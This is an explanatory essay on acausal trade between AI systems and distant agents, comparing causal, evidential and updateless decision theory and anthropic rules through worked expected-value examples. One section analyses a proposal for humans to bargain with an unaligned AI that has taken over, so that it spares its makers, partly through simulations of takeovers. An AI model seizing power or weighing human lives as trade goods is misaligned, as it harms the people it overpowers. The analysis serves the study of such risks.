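# Evaluating acausal trade between AI systems and distant agents: expected value across possible worlds, and how to treat uncertainty about which world one is in

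## What acausal trade is, and what has to be decided about a deal

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who have no causal contact with each other, in which each does something the other values because it expects the other to do likewise. They can't exchange messages or goods, or punish each other for cheating. *Acausal trade*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, classes it as a speculative form of cooperation. That is fair, since neither side can ever check that the other did its part. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Most of the discussion concerns superintelligent AI systems because, as Caspar Oesterheld explains in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), each party needs a model of the other, such as a copy of its source code.

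Suppose two AI systems are in galaxies so far apart that no signal will ever cross between them. The first, the gardener, runs a dry planet rich in metal, and its designers gave it the single goal that gardens exist. With all its resources, it can make either one garden or ten telescopes. The second runs a wet planet with hardly any metal, and its goal is that telescopes exist. It can make either one telescope or ten gardens. Together they make one garden and one telescope if each serves its own goal, but ten of each if each serves the other's.

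Neither system will ever see what it gets from the trade, so the deal works only because the gardener wants gardens to exist, wherever they are. If it wanted gardens to look at, the other system would have nothing to offer. The wiki of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, gives human examples of this kind of wish: people care about suffering in countries they know almost nothing about, and wish that the long dead had suffered less.

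The gardener could cheat by planting its own garden and hoping that the other system delivers anyway, which would leave it with eleven. The standard answer on LessWrong is that a partner able to predict the gardener well enough to trade with it would also predict the betrayal, however late it came, and would not deliver. This answer depends heavily on how good the prediction is. The prediction can also become circular. If each side resolves to deliver only if the other does, each must work out what the other will do, which depends in turn on its own choice, and so on without end. Oesterheld cites work showing that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes escape this loop. The loop never starts if the two agents reason so alike that each can treat its own decision as evidence about the other's. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent cooperates with many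 distant agents at once, is based on this kind of reasoning.

### Three kinds of distant agent

A distant agent is a trading partner out of causal reach, and an agent can be out of reach in quite different ways.

The other agent may be far away. Because light has a finite speed and space is expanding, nothing from some regions will ever reach us. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that a spatially infinite universe was the simplest and most popular model at the time. Such a universe contains very many civilisations that can never meet. Whether one of them contains a system that wants telescopes is an ordinary question of fact, though a hard one.

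The distant agent may also live in another quantum branch. On Hugh Everett's "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event with several possible outcomes has all of them, each in its own branch of reality. The distant agent could then be on this planet, in a branch where some chance event turned out differently. The branch share of an event is the fraction of branches in which it happens, with each branch weighted by its squared amplitude, a number the theory assigns to it. This is different from a degree of confidence, since a person could be certain that something happens in exactly a tenth of the branches. Physicists disagree about Everett's interpretation, and support for it ranges from 10% to 50% in the tentative polls that Oesterheld collects.

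The strangest kind of trading partner is an agent in a world that may not exist. A possible world is one complete way things could be, including the agents in it and what they do. Only one such world may be real. Some philosophers, called modal realists, hold that every possible world exists just as this one does, so these partners would exist too. But Oesterheld notes that if everything happens in some world whatever anyone does, no action seems better than any other.

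The kind of distance matters once the gardener learns something about its own situation. Suppose it was unsure whether its planet would turn out dry or wet, then finds that it is dry. If a wet planet exists in another galaxy or another branch, it still exists after this discovery. But if "wet" was only a way this one world might have gone, there is no wet planet, and building telescopes for its owner seems to benefit nobody. Whether an agent should still keep its side of such a deal is the most disputed question in the subject.

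### Expected value, updating and three decision theories

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected value of an act as the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome multiplied by a weight, the probability of the circumstances that produce it. Suppose the gardener thinks there is a 30% chance that the far system plants ten gardens if the gardener builds telescopes, and a 5% chance if the gardener does not. Building telescopes is then worth 0.30 × 10 = 3 gardens and staying at home is worth 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, so the gardener should build. If both chances were 30%, staying at home would be better, because it would be worth 4 gardens and building telescopes would still be worth 3. The size of the chance matters less than the dependence, which is how much more likely the distant agent is to do its part if this agent does than if it does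 not. Here the dependence must exceed ten percentage points for the deal to be worth making.

Updating means changing one's credences, or degrees of belief, when evidence comes in. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. At first, the chance of drawing red is one half. After one red ball is removed, it is four in nine, and after two, it is three in eight. Possibilities that the evidence rules out get zero credence, and the credence they had is redistributed among the rest.

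Everyone agrees that the weights should depend on the act. In the textbook chapter's example, a student lists two possibilities, "will pass" and "won't pass", sees that not studying is more fun in either case, and concludes that she need not study. She overlooks that studying raises her chance of passing. Decision theories differ over which kind of dependence should count.

In causal decision theory (CDT), only causal dependence counts. Paul Weirich identifies this as the theory's distinguishing feature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Nothing the gardener builds can affect the wet planet, so a gardener that follows CDT must use the same figure whether or not it builds telescopes, and it stays at home. However, a CDT agent that expects someone to copy or model it tomorrow has a causal reason to bind itself today, because the binding will shape the copies.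 As Oesterheld observes, that reason does not extend to agents elsewhere whose likeness to it has nothing to do with its future self.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on its own actions "as if they'd been seen as evidence", as LessWrong's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. If the gardener found that it had built telescopes, it would learn something about how systems of its type behave, and the figures of 30% and 5% reflect what it would learn. Under EDT, the difference between those figures therefore counts in the gardener's decision, and the deal can go ahead.

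Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the newest of them. A UDT agent picks the policy that looks best under the weights it first gave to possible worlds, and it keeps counting worlds that later evidence rules out. Wei Dai framed the theory for an AI with access to its own source code. The AI considers what would follow, everywhere that code or its logical equivalent runs, if the code returned one answer instead of another. Its policy can still respond to evidence. In the urn game, the best policy is to answer with the share of red balls remaining, because that scores best over all the orders in which the balls might come out. UDT departs from CDT and EDT in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone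 who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A follower of UDT pays if the coin lands tails. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, though they would have seen the value of agreeing before the toss.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The three theories are easiest to compare in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, who faces the same choice in an identical room. The payoffs here come from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's version of the game in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

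| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $3 each | you $0, copy $5 |
| **You defect** | you $5, copy $0 | $1 each |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the copy does. She gets $5 instead of $3 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if it defects. A player who follows CDT therefore defects, as does the copy, and each gets $1. A player who follows EDT expects the copy to do whatever she does, so she cooperates to get $3 rather than $1. A player who follows UDT treats the two moves as outputs of the same procedure and also cooperates, because that is the best output.

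David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defended defection no matter how alike the two players are or how sure they are of deciding alike. He argued that neither player's choice affects whether the other betrays him, so each gets more money by defecting. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, replied with a story about a man crossing a plain who reaches what looks like a giant mirror, touches it, and feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical, and he has met his double. When he kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies on the far side. He did not cause the second death, but Leslie says he "quasi-caused" it, and that this is as good as causing for getting things done. On Leslie's view, the argument for defecting wrongly treats the two players' choices as disconnected.

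Lewis and Leslie disagree about how to fill in "if I had done otherwise". Lewis holds the other player's move fixed, while Leslie lets it vary with his own. No experiment will settle this. If a cooperator gets $3, a defender of CDT can always reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have earned $5. Oesterheld concedes this point, although he sides against CDT.

EDT and UDT recommend different choices when an agent learns relevant news before choosing. Oesterheld imagines twenty like-minded people playing a game by post. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and a player who defects gets $5, so everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. On the way to post her card, a player meets a postal worker with a near-perfect record of predictions, who tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost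 no new evidence about theirs, so under EDT she defects. The others have all heard much the same thing, and defect for the same reason. Players who had committed to a policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker told them would have done far better.

### Where the idea came from

Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced the puzzle that started the argument in print. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The money is already in place when the player chooses. Philosophers have never agreed on whether the player should take one box or both. Oesterheld cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of them favoured both boxes and 20% favoured one.

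Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma contains this same problem once for each prisoner, with the other prisoner standing in for the predictor. He also showed that the two ways of reasoning conflict when the player's estimate of the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the small prize divided by the large one. For the sums in Newcomb's problem, this threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. For the gardener, who gives up one garden in the hope of ten, it is 0.55, which is the same condition as the ten-point gap. So a trading partner can be far from a perfect copy if the gains are large compared with what the trader gives up.

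Hofstadter brought the idea of cooperation without contact to a wide readership in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do, every ideal reasoner in the same position must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Knowing this, each should make the choice that is best if everyone makes it. He called this superrationality and tested it on twenty friends, each playing the $3, $1, $5 and $0 game against the other nineteen. If all of them had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Several of the six gave reasons unrelated to his argument.

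The move from reasoning about similar agents to trade between strangers with different goals came largely from LessWrong. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the forum's start to February 2009, Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging to 19 March 2009, and Wei Dai's post to 13 August 2009. Joshua Fox and others wrote the forum's wiki article on acausal trade in 2012.

### What an evaluator has to settle

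Someone evaluating whether a particular AI system should take part in such a deal begins with what each side would give up, in which world, and how much the other side values it there. For example, building telescopes for a partner is wasteful if the partner turns out not to care about telescopes in other galaxies.

An AI system evaluating a deal must also decide what its weight on the distant agent's world means. The weight may be a credence, which evidence can reduce to zero. Or it may be a caring weight, which measures how much the system values what happens in that world and need not change with evidence about which world is real. The same deal can be worth making under one interpretation and worthless under the other.

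To tell whether a deal is a trade, the evaluator has to ask not only about the weights but also whether the two agents' choices depend on each other, and how strongly. If the distant agent would do its part, or refuse to, no matter what the AI did, then whatever the AI gives is a gift.

Only then do the two systems have a surplus to divide and terms to settle. The gardener gains from any deal that is certain to bring it more than one garden, and the other system gains from any deal that is certain to bring it more than one telescope. Many exchange rates meet both conditions, but the two systems can't negotiate to choose one. A partner that can predict the AI can also threaten it.

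The last question is whether this AI would accept the deal. It might follow causal decision theory (CDT) and see no deal to accept. It might not care what happens beyond its own reach. Or it might suspect that it is in a simulation and that it should please the people running the simulation instead.

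## Writing the deal down as an expected value

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong published a deliberately simple model of acausal trade. Treutlein (2023) later reproduced some of its results in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The model has N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability p_i and has a utility function u_i, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Each agent can act only in its own room, where it can pursue its own goal or accept a lower u_i to raise the utility of an agent in another room. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are, what the others want, or whether a given room is occupied.

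Armstrong leaves out infinite worlds because it is unclear how to rank outcomes across infinitely many disconnected places. Treutlein also assumes a finite number of agents, and admits that this is a problem because the most likely universe large enough for ECL is infinite. The model also has no method for comparing one agent's utility with another's. Multiplying all the gardener's utilities by ten would change none of its choices but make every deal look ten times as good for the gardener. Armstrong takes the numbers as given and calls a deal fair if both sides gain equally. He also ignores deals that agents might have made before they existed.

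In the two-room case, agent 1 knows that it exists, so it counts what it gives up, c, in full. Agent 2 exists only with probability p_2, so a benefit b from agent 2 is worth p_2 × b. If agent 2 provides this benefit exactly when agent 1 gives up c, agent 1 should make the trade when p_2 × b is greater than c. For example, if there is a one in five chance that room 2 is occupied, agent 1 needs more than five units back for each unit it gives up.

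### The acceptance rule

This sum gives Agent 1's own room a weight of one. An AI may want to give its own world a smaller weight, for example because it is judging the deal before it knows where it is, or because its world is one of several real branches. Let A be the world where the AI can do its part of the deal, and B the world where the distant agent can do its part. The AI gives up c in A, which has weight w_A, and may receive b in B, which has weight w_B. The arithmetic is the same whether these weights are credences or caring weights.

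Let P₁ be the chance that the distant agent pays if the AI pays, and P₀ the chance that it pays if the AI does not. Then the two options are worth:

- paying: w_B × P₁ × b − w_A × c
- not paying: w_B × P₀ × b

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves w_B × (P₁ − P₀) × b − w_A × c. The difference P₁ − P₀ is the dependence, d. So the AI gains from paying when

w_B × d × b > w_A × c.

The gardener's choice is a special case in which d is 0.25 and both weights are one, because both galaxies are real.

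The distant agent does the same sum with the worlds swapped, since it pays in B and benefits in A. If paying costs it k and the AI's act is worth g to it, it gains when

w_A × d′ × g > w_B × k.

Here d′ is the distant agent's estimate of how much the AI's choice depends on the distant agent's choice. This estimate may differ from d. The cost k may also differ from b, because the two agents may value the same thing differently.

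Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example with money. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. They choose without seeing each other's move, and each thinks that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If the deal is for Bob to send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33. Both come to about 17 cents. Alice would expect to lose money if Bob's payment were below $2, and Bob would if it were above $2.50.

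### One planet for ten

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that humans who keep control of superintelligent AI should trade for the lives of humans who do not. A hostile AI would leave its makers one planet in the world where it took over, and in exchange the humans who kept control would give such an AI ten planets in theirs.

Suppose that the AI's world has a weight of 0.8 and the survivors' world 0.2, and that the AI values each extra planet as much as the last. If the survivors give up ten planets if and only if the AI gives up one, d is 1 and the AI gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 planets. It would break even if d were 0.4, or if d were 1 and the survivors gave up only four planets. A larger return can make up for weaker dependence. If d were 0.5, for instance, the AI would gain only if the survivors gave up more than eight planets.

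The survivors give up ten planets in a world with weight 0.2, which subtracts 2 from the weighted sum. In return, they save one planet in a world with weight 0.8. Even at full dependence, they gain only if that planet is worth more than 2.5 ordinary planets to them. At a dependence of 0.5, it must be worth more than five.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare wherever it occurs, would value the saved planet at roughly one ordinary planet. On this view, the deal loses 1.2 planets, exactly what the AI gains, and Matolcsi accepts that it is a bad deal. He would still make the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, which is a reason to value their planet far more than an empty one.

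### When some price suits both sides

If the AI gives up one planet, it must receive at least w_A / (w_B × d) planets in return. If the survivors value the saved planet as much as v ordinary ones, they can give at most v × d′ × w_A / w_B. With the weights above, full dependence and v equal to one, both limits are four planets, so the AI gains only if it receives more than four, which would leave the survivors worse off. Other weights would change the limits, but the two would still be equal. So if both sides use the same weights and have linear returns in the same good, no number of planets leaves both better off.

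Suitable terms exist only if v × d × d′ is greater than one. Finnveden derives a general form of this condition, defining an agent's leverage as the benefit it can give per unit of its own loss. If either side can scale its contribution up or down, a deal exists when the product of both leverages and both dependences exceeds one. For Alice and Bob, the product is 5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The gardener and its partner each have a leverage of ten, so a deal exists whenever d × d′ exceeds 0.01.

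Different goals can supply the leverage, but they aren't enough by themselves. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and humans want happy lives, and every planet can be used equally well for either. Trade would then only change which planets are used for which goal. The gardener's trade works because each planet is better suited to the other system's goal. Treutlein describes this using marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which each world can give up a little of one good to get a little more of the other. Both sides can gain when those rates differ.

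Diminishing returns can make the rates differ even if the two worlds are physically alike. In one of Treutlein's examples, adapted from Armstrong, one agent has ten units of resources and another has five. The first gets one unit of utility from every unit of resources that either agent spends on its goal. The second gets less from each further unit spent in the same place, so producing x units of utility there takes x²/2 units of resources. If each agent spends only on its own goal, the first ends up with 10 units of utility and the second with about 3.16. If instead the first spends 1.85 of its units on the second's goal, and the second spends 3.15 of its units on the first's, they end up with 11.3 and about 3.85.

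This depends on returns diminishing separately in each world. If the survivors' returns diminished with the total number of planets in all worlds, a planet saved in the AI's world would be worth no more to them than another planet in their own. For the trade to be worthwhile, they would need some special attachment to the saved planet, such as Matolcsi's concern for particular people.

Whether there is a deal also depends on whether the two sides use the same weights. Suppose that the AI still uses 0.8 and 0.2, but the survivors give 0.8 to their own world and 0.2 to the AI's. They would have to value the saved planet at more than 40 ordinary ones to pay ten, and at more than 16 to pay even the AI's minimum of four. A disagreement in the other direction could create a deal where none existed. If the survivors gave the AI's world a weight of 0.9 and their own 0.1, they would pay up to nine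 planets for one ordinary planet. If the weights are beliefs about the same question, though, the deal is more like a bet than a trade, and each side accepts because it thinks the other is mistaken.

Treutlein considers the first kind of disagreement more plausible, because agents will tend to think their own type is common. He models two types of agent with different goals and equal resources, where utility grows with the square root of spending. His formulas give a gain from trade of 41% if each agent thinks any other agent is equally likely to be of either type. The gain falls to 5% if each agent thinks the chance that another agent is of the other type is one in four, and to 0.6% if it thinks the chance is one in ten.

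Armstrong called this steep fall a "double decrease". In his version, an agent that has already raised its partner's utility by x gives up x of its own utility for each further unit. If the partner exists with probability q, it is worth continuing until the next unit would require giving up q, for a total loss of q²/2. The partner does the same, so each agent has a probability q of receiving q. Its expected return is q², and its expected net gain is q²/2. Halving q therefore cuts the net gain to a quarter, because each agent is less likely to receive anything and receives less if it does.

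The gains fall much more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of spending. With a billion units of resources, Treutlein's formulas give gains of 93%, 30% and 9% for the same three beliefs. An evaluator who is wrong about how utility grows with spending can therefore misestimate the gains by a factor of more than ten.

### When there are many agents on each side

So far, the calculation has included only what the AI gives up in one place. In a very large universe, an AI that decides to make this sacrifice also gets evidence that other AIs with the same goal will make it, and it cares about their losses as much as its own.

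Finnveden works through a case in which a paperclip maximiser can make paperclips for $6 each or staples for $1 each. Elsewhere, a staple maximiser can make either for $6. The paperclip maximiser can make six staples for the price of one paperclip, so its leverage is 6. The staple maximiser's leverage is 1. If each puts its dependence on the other at 0.1, the product is 6 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06, and they have no deal.

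Suppose the universe contains huge numbers of paperclip and staple maximisers. If one paperclip maximiser cooperates, each staple maximiser becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and each other paperclip maximiser 20 points more likely. Its own room hardly matters next to all the others, so its losses and gains both come through dependence. Finnveden therefore divides the earlier product by 0.2 × 0.2. The result is 1.5, so a deal is possible. The number of agents on each side doesn't affect the result, because the terms can be uneven enough to offset any difference in numbers.

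The deal's value depends on how strong the dependence is between agents with different goals compared with agents who share a goal. If the figure of 0.1 were 0.05, the product would be 0.375 and the deal would no longer be worth making. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. On that model, many deals that seem worth making would not be.

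### Three numbers that all go by the name "probability"

Suppose someone says that humans have a 20% chance of keeping control of superintelligent AI. The weight of 0.2 could come from this statement, but it is ambiguous. It may mean that humans keep control in a fifth of the quantum branches that start from today. Or it may express a credence about that share. The speaker may think the problem is either so easy that humans succeed in practically every branch or so hard that they fail in practically every branch, and give the first possibility 20%. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in a comment that Matolcsi quotes, and guessed that the outcome was "grossly overdetermined".

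The difference can determine whether the deal is worth making. If the branch share is 0.2, an AI that has taken over can expect survivors in other branches, and its expected gain is still 1.2 planets. But if humans succeed either in every branch or in none, an AI that has taken over knows that they succeeded in none, so no branch contains anyone who could give it anything in return. The weights become 0 and 1, and the deal loses it a planet. To keep using 0.2, the AI would have to count a world that it knows is not real, as a follower of UDT does.

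Evidence changes credences about a branch share without changing the share. *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant*, a paper on probability in Everett's interpretation, gives the formula for chances in general. Let H_p be the hypothesis that a result has chance p on each trial. After M occurrences in N trials, the new credence in H_p is

Cr(H_p) × (N choose M) × pᴹ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴹ / Cr(M occurrences in N trials),

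where Cr stands for the credence before the trials. After many trials, nearly all the credence is on values of p close to M/N.

A hostile AI has only one trial to learn from, its own takeover. Suppose it began with equal credence in survivors' shares of 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The takeover multiplies its credence in the first by 0.9 and in the second by 0.7. After rescaling, the average share is 0.1875, and the deal is still good. Suppose instead that it began with 20% credence in a share of 1 and 80% in a share of 0. The average is again 0.2, but the takeover rules out a share of 1, so the average falls to zero.

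The AI's credence about its own location is also a separate quantity. An AI that has just been switched on and knows that the survivors' share is 0.2 might think it 20% likely that it is in one of the survivors' branches. Once it has taken over, that credence is zero, but the branch share is still 0.2. An evaluator who put the location credence into the sum would get 0 × 10 − 1 × 1 = −1 and reject the deal. This is a mistake if the AI cares about planets in other branches, because the ten planets are still there.

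The use of squared amplitude as a weight is disputed. According to the philosophers Steeger and Read, defenders of Everett's interpretation agree that chance should be derived from principles about uncertain belief but disagree about how. Critics say every such derivation is circular.

A branch share can be tiny even if the corresponding credence is not. Soares considered a case in which humans in the losing branches were 75 even-odds quantum events away from success. The survivors' share would then be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², and they could hardly buy the losers a single star with all the matter they controlled. He later explained that he chose 75 as the threshold for buying one star, not as an estimate of the share. Matolcsi finds such a small share implausible because an accident, such as a nuclear strike on Taiwan that halted chip development, could change the outcome within a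 few years.

### Paying many kinds of AI in proportion

Soares also pointed out that hostile AIs would want different things. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would struggle to tell which kind had killed the humans in other branches. So any particular AI would seem to have almost no chance of getting anything from the survivors.

Matolcsi answers that the survivors can sample from the kinds of AI that humans might have built, and give planets to whichever kind comes up. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds, and one of them makes paperclips. It takes over in 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008 of all branches. In each of their own branches, the survivors draw one kind at random and give it ten planets, so the paperclip maker receives planets in 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002 of all branches. Its gain is 0.0002 × 10 − 0.0008 × 1 = 0.0012 planets. This is a thousandth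 of the earlier gain, but still positive, because both weights have shrunk by the same factor. The survivors in each branch still give away only ten planets.

The sampling has to be fairly accurate. If 60% of the draws went to kinds of AI that never take over anywhere, the ones that do would receive an average of four planets instead of ten, and would only break even. Soares at first expected the survivors to waste nearly all the planets they gave away like this. He withdrew the objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi, and now agrees that an AI should accept the deal if it can't predict any difference between the values of the AIs that really arise and the values of those the survivors sample.

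Sampling does not change the ratio of survivors' branches to takeover branches. If there were a billion takeover branches for each survivors' branch, the survivors would have to offer more than a billion planets for each planet they wanted to save. A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued for the same limit by comparing the deal to a dispute over a pie. If one person would win a fight for the pie with probability 1 − p, a settlement might give the other a share roughly proportional to p. Promising to simulate the opponent many times would not increase that share.

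## First treatment of the weights: uncertainty about one's world as ordinary belief

Most people would take a weight of 0.2 on a world to be a belief. On this treatment, there are facts about which world is real and where in it the agent is. The agent is uncertain about them, so it has credences, which evidence changes as it would change a credence about tomorrow's weather.

DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has defended this treatment at length. Wei Dai once suggested four things that probabilities might be, and DiGiovanni chooses beliefs about which world is real. When he forms such beliefs, he doesn't think he is working out how much he cares about each world. He grants that it is a mystery why the world is this way and not some other, but he doesn't think this mystery is a reason to believe in other worlds.

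Whether there is always a fact about where an agent is depends on what an agent is. In a thread on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, Dai says he treats agents as algorithms, as UDT does, because an AI can know its own source code exactly but could never know itself in that much detail as a physical object. But an algorithm may run in many places at once, and then it has no single location. DiGiovanni replies that algorithms are abstractions people use to describe physical processes. If someone copied him, he expects he would go on to live one copy's life and not the other's, even if nothing explained why it was that one.

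### Where the starting credences come from

An agent needs starting credences before evidence can change them. DiGiovanni accepts the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that an agent can't tell apart, all else being equal. The principle is little help in comparing a world of one galaxy with a world of endless galaxies, because these differ in obvious ways.

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives more weight to simpler worlds. It treats each world as the output of a computer program. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A world's weight is the sum over all the programs that produce it, and the shortest usually contributes most. If the shortest program for one world is 100 bits long and the shortest for another is 110, the first world gets roughly 1,000 times the weight of the second.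 When evidence comes in, the agent drops every program whose output conflicts with it and rescales the weights of the rest.

A simple world can still be enormous. A short program can run every possible program by alternating between them, and its output contains every agent that a computer could simulate. Someone who uses the universal prior may therefore give serious weight to a world full of trading partners. The speed prior, which also penalises long running times, gives that world very little weight.

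The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language multiplies the weights by at most a fixed factor, but that factor could be a million. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, either. Two AIs could both adopt it and still disagree about whether a distant agent is likely enough to exist to be worth trading with.

### Finding out where one is

Learning "I am on a dry planet" is different from learning "there is a dry planet". Philosophers disagree about how the first should change an agent's credences. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) compares the main rules. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent multiplies its credence in each world by the number of observers there who have its evidence, then rescales. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it multiplies by the share of that world's observers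 who have its evidence. Under a minimal version of SSA, the agent just rules out worlds where nobody has its evidence.

Suppose the gardener is equally confident in two worlds. The small one has ten observers, one of whom has exactly the gardener's evidence, and no telescope-maker. The large one has 900 observers, nine of whom have the gardener's evidence, and a telescope-maker. Under SIA, the gardener's credence in the large world rises to 0.9, because nine observers there have its evidence and only one does in the small world. Under SSA, the credence falls to 0.09, because the share of observers with that evidence is one in a hundred in the large world and one in ten in the small one. Under minimal SSA, the credence stays at 0.5.

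These differences can decide whether the gardener should trade. Suppose the telescope-maker, if it exists, can plant ten gardens in return for one, and the dependence is 0.25. Leaving aside the other gardeners, giving up one garden brings an expected 2.25 gardens under SIA, 1.25 under minimal SSA and 0.23 under SSA, so the gardener should refuse only under SSA.

DiGiovanni traces the disagreement between SSA and SIA to the chance that I exist in a given world. The chance that I have my evidence in that world is the chance that I exist there multiplied by the share of its observers who have that evidence. If I was bound to exist in any suitable world, the result is SSA. If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, that number cancels out and the result is SIA. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out how likely they were to exist.

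Both rules have awkward results. If one cosmological theory implies a trillion times as many observers like us as another, SIA favours it by a trillion to one before any astronomical evidence is considered. If the numbers of observers are infinite, the ratio may have no definite value. SSA's results depend on who counts as an observer. If 800 of the large world's observers are animals, and the gardener decides that animals don't count, its credence in the large world rises from 0.09 to 0.47.

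Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this reasoning applies not only to observers but to any set of things when we are uncertain how one of them was selected. That fits the view that these weights are ordinary beliefs, but it doesn't settle which rule the gardener should use. A pollster knows how she drew her sample, but as DiGiovanni points out, it is unclear what the sampling procedure would be when the question is which observer one is.

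### Which deals survive

If the weights are credences, w_B in the acceptance rule is the agent's credence, given all its evidence, that the distant agent's world exists. So the gardener would still accept its deal with a system in another galaxy after learning that its own planet is dry.

Other evidence can still end the trade. Suppose the gardener thinks it equally likely that half of all planets are wet or that one in ten is, and that every wet planet has a telescope-maker. The chance that a particular distant planet has one is then 0.3. With a dependence of 0.5 and ten gardens on offer, the expected return on one garden is 1.5 gardens. The gardener then finds that its three nearest neighbours are dry. Its credence that half of all planets are wet falls to 0.15, and the chance that the distant planet has a telescope-maker falls to 0.16. The expected return is now 0.8 gardens, less than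 the one it would give up, so it should not trade.

If the partner is in another quantum branch, the uncertainty is about whether the branches are real. Suppose an even-odds quantum event made the gardener's planet dry, and the gardener's credence in Everett's interpretation is 0.3. If the gardener counts its own branch in full, it should give up one garden for ten only if the dependence is more than a third.

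A deal with an agent in a world that the evidence has ruled out is worth nothing, because the payoff, however many gardens it includes, is multiplied by a probability of zero. Likewise, if the distant agent learns that the gardener's world was never real, it has no reason to keep its part of the deal.

An agent can think a world is unreal and still give it a credence above zero. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* observes that ignoring empirical evidence fits well with Platonism or modal realism, on which the other worlds exist too. At full dependence, an agent with a credence of 0.05 in modal realism could accept a deal that returned more than twenty times what it gave up. DiGiovanni is unconvinced by the best-known argument for this kind of view, Max Tegmark's case that every mathematical structure exists.

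An AI can also wrongly conclude that its evidence rules out a world. The hostile AI in the earlier example began with 20% credence that humans always keep control and 80% that they never do, and its own takeover seemed to rule out the first possibility. But in the main version of the proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the surviving humans run simulations in which AIs take over, and reward those that spare their makers. If the simulations are good enough, the survivors' world also contains AIs with exactly this evidence. With ten such simulations in the survivors' world and one real takeover in the other, SIA raises the AI's credence in the survivors' world to 0.71, while minimal SSA leaves it at 0.2. The AI then has a reason to cooperate even if it cares only about the real world, because it may be in a simulation that the survivors are running.

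### The case against consistency over time

An agent that treats its weights this way will sometimes refuse to do what it earlier wanted itself to do, as in counterfactual mugging. Critics see this as a sign of irrationality. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni answers with the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. A person on Sunday and the same person on Monday may share values, but they have different evidence and face different decisions. On this view, they are separate decision-makers, just as two different people are. The Monday self should do what is best given what she knows then. Neither self has necessarily chosen badly if their choices together produce a worse result than another pair of choices would have.

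The critics' favourite example is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. DiGiovanni discusses one from the philosopher Rachael Briggs (2010). Here is a version with stakes in whole dollars. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that pays her $17 on heads and costs her $14 on tails. They then put her to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it landed tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, they offer her a second bet, which costs her $19 on heads and pays her $6 on tails.

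The first bet has an expected value of $1.50, so she takes it. When she wakes, her credence in tails under SIA is two thirds, because tails has twice as many awakenings. If she also follows EDT, she reasons that she will choose the same way at both awakenings, so the second bet would pay her $12 in total if the coin landed tails. Its expected value seems to be ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67, so she takes it too. Together, the two bets lose her $2 whichever way the coin landed. Critics say that she counted the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings.

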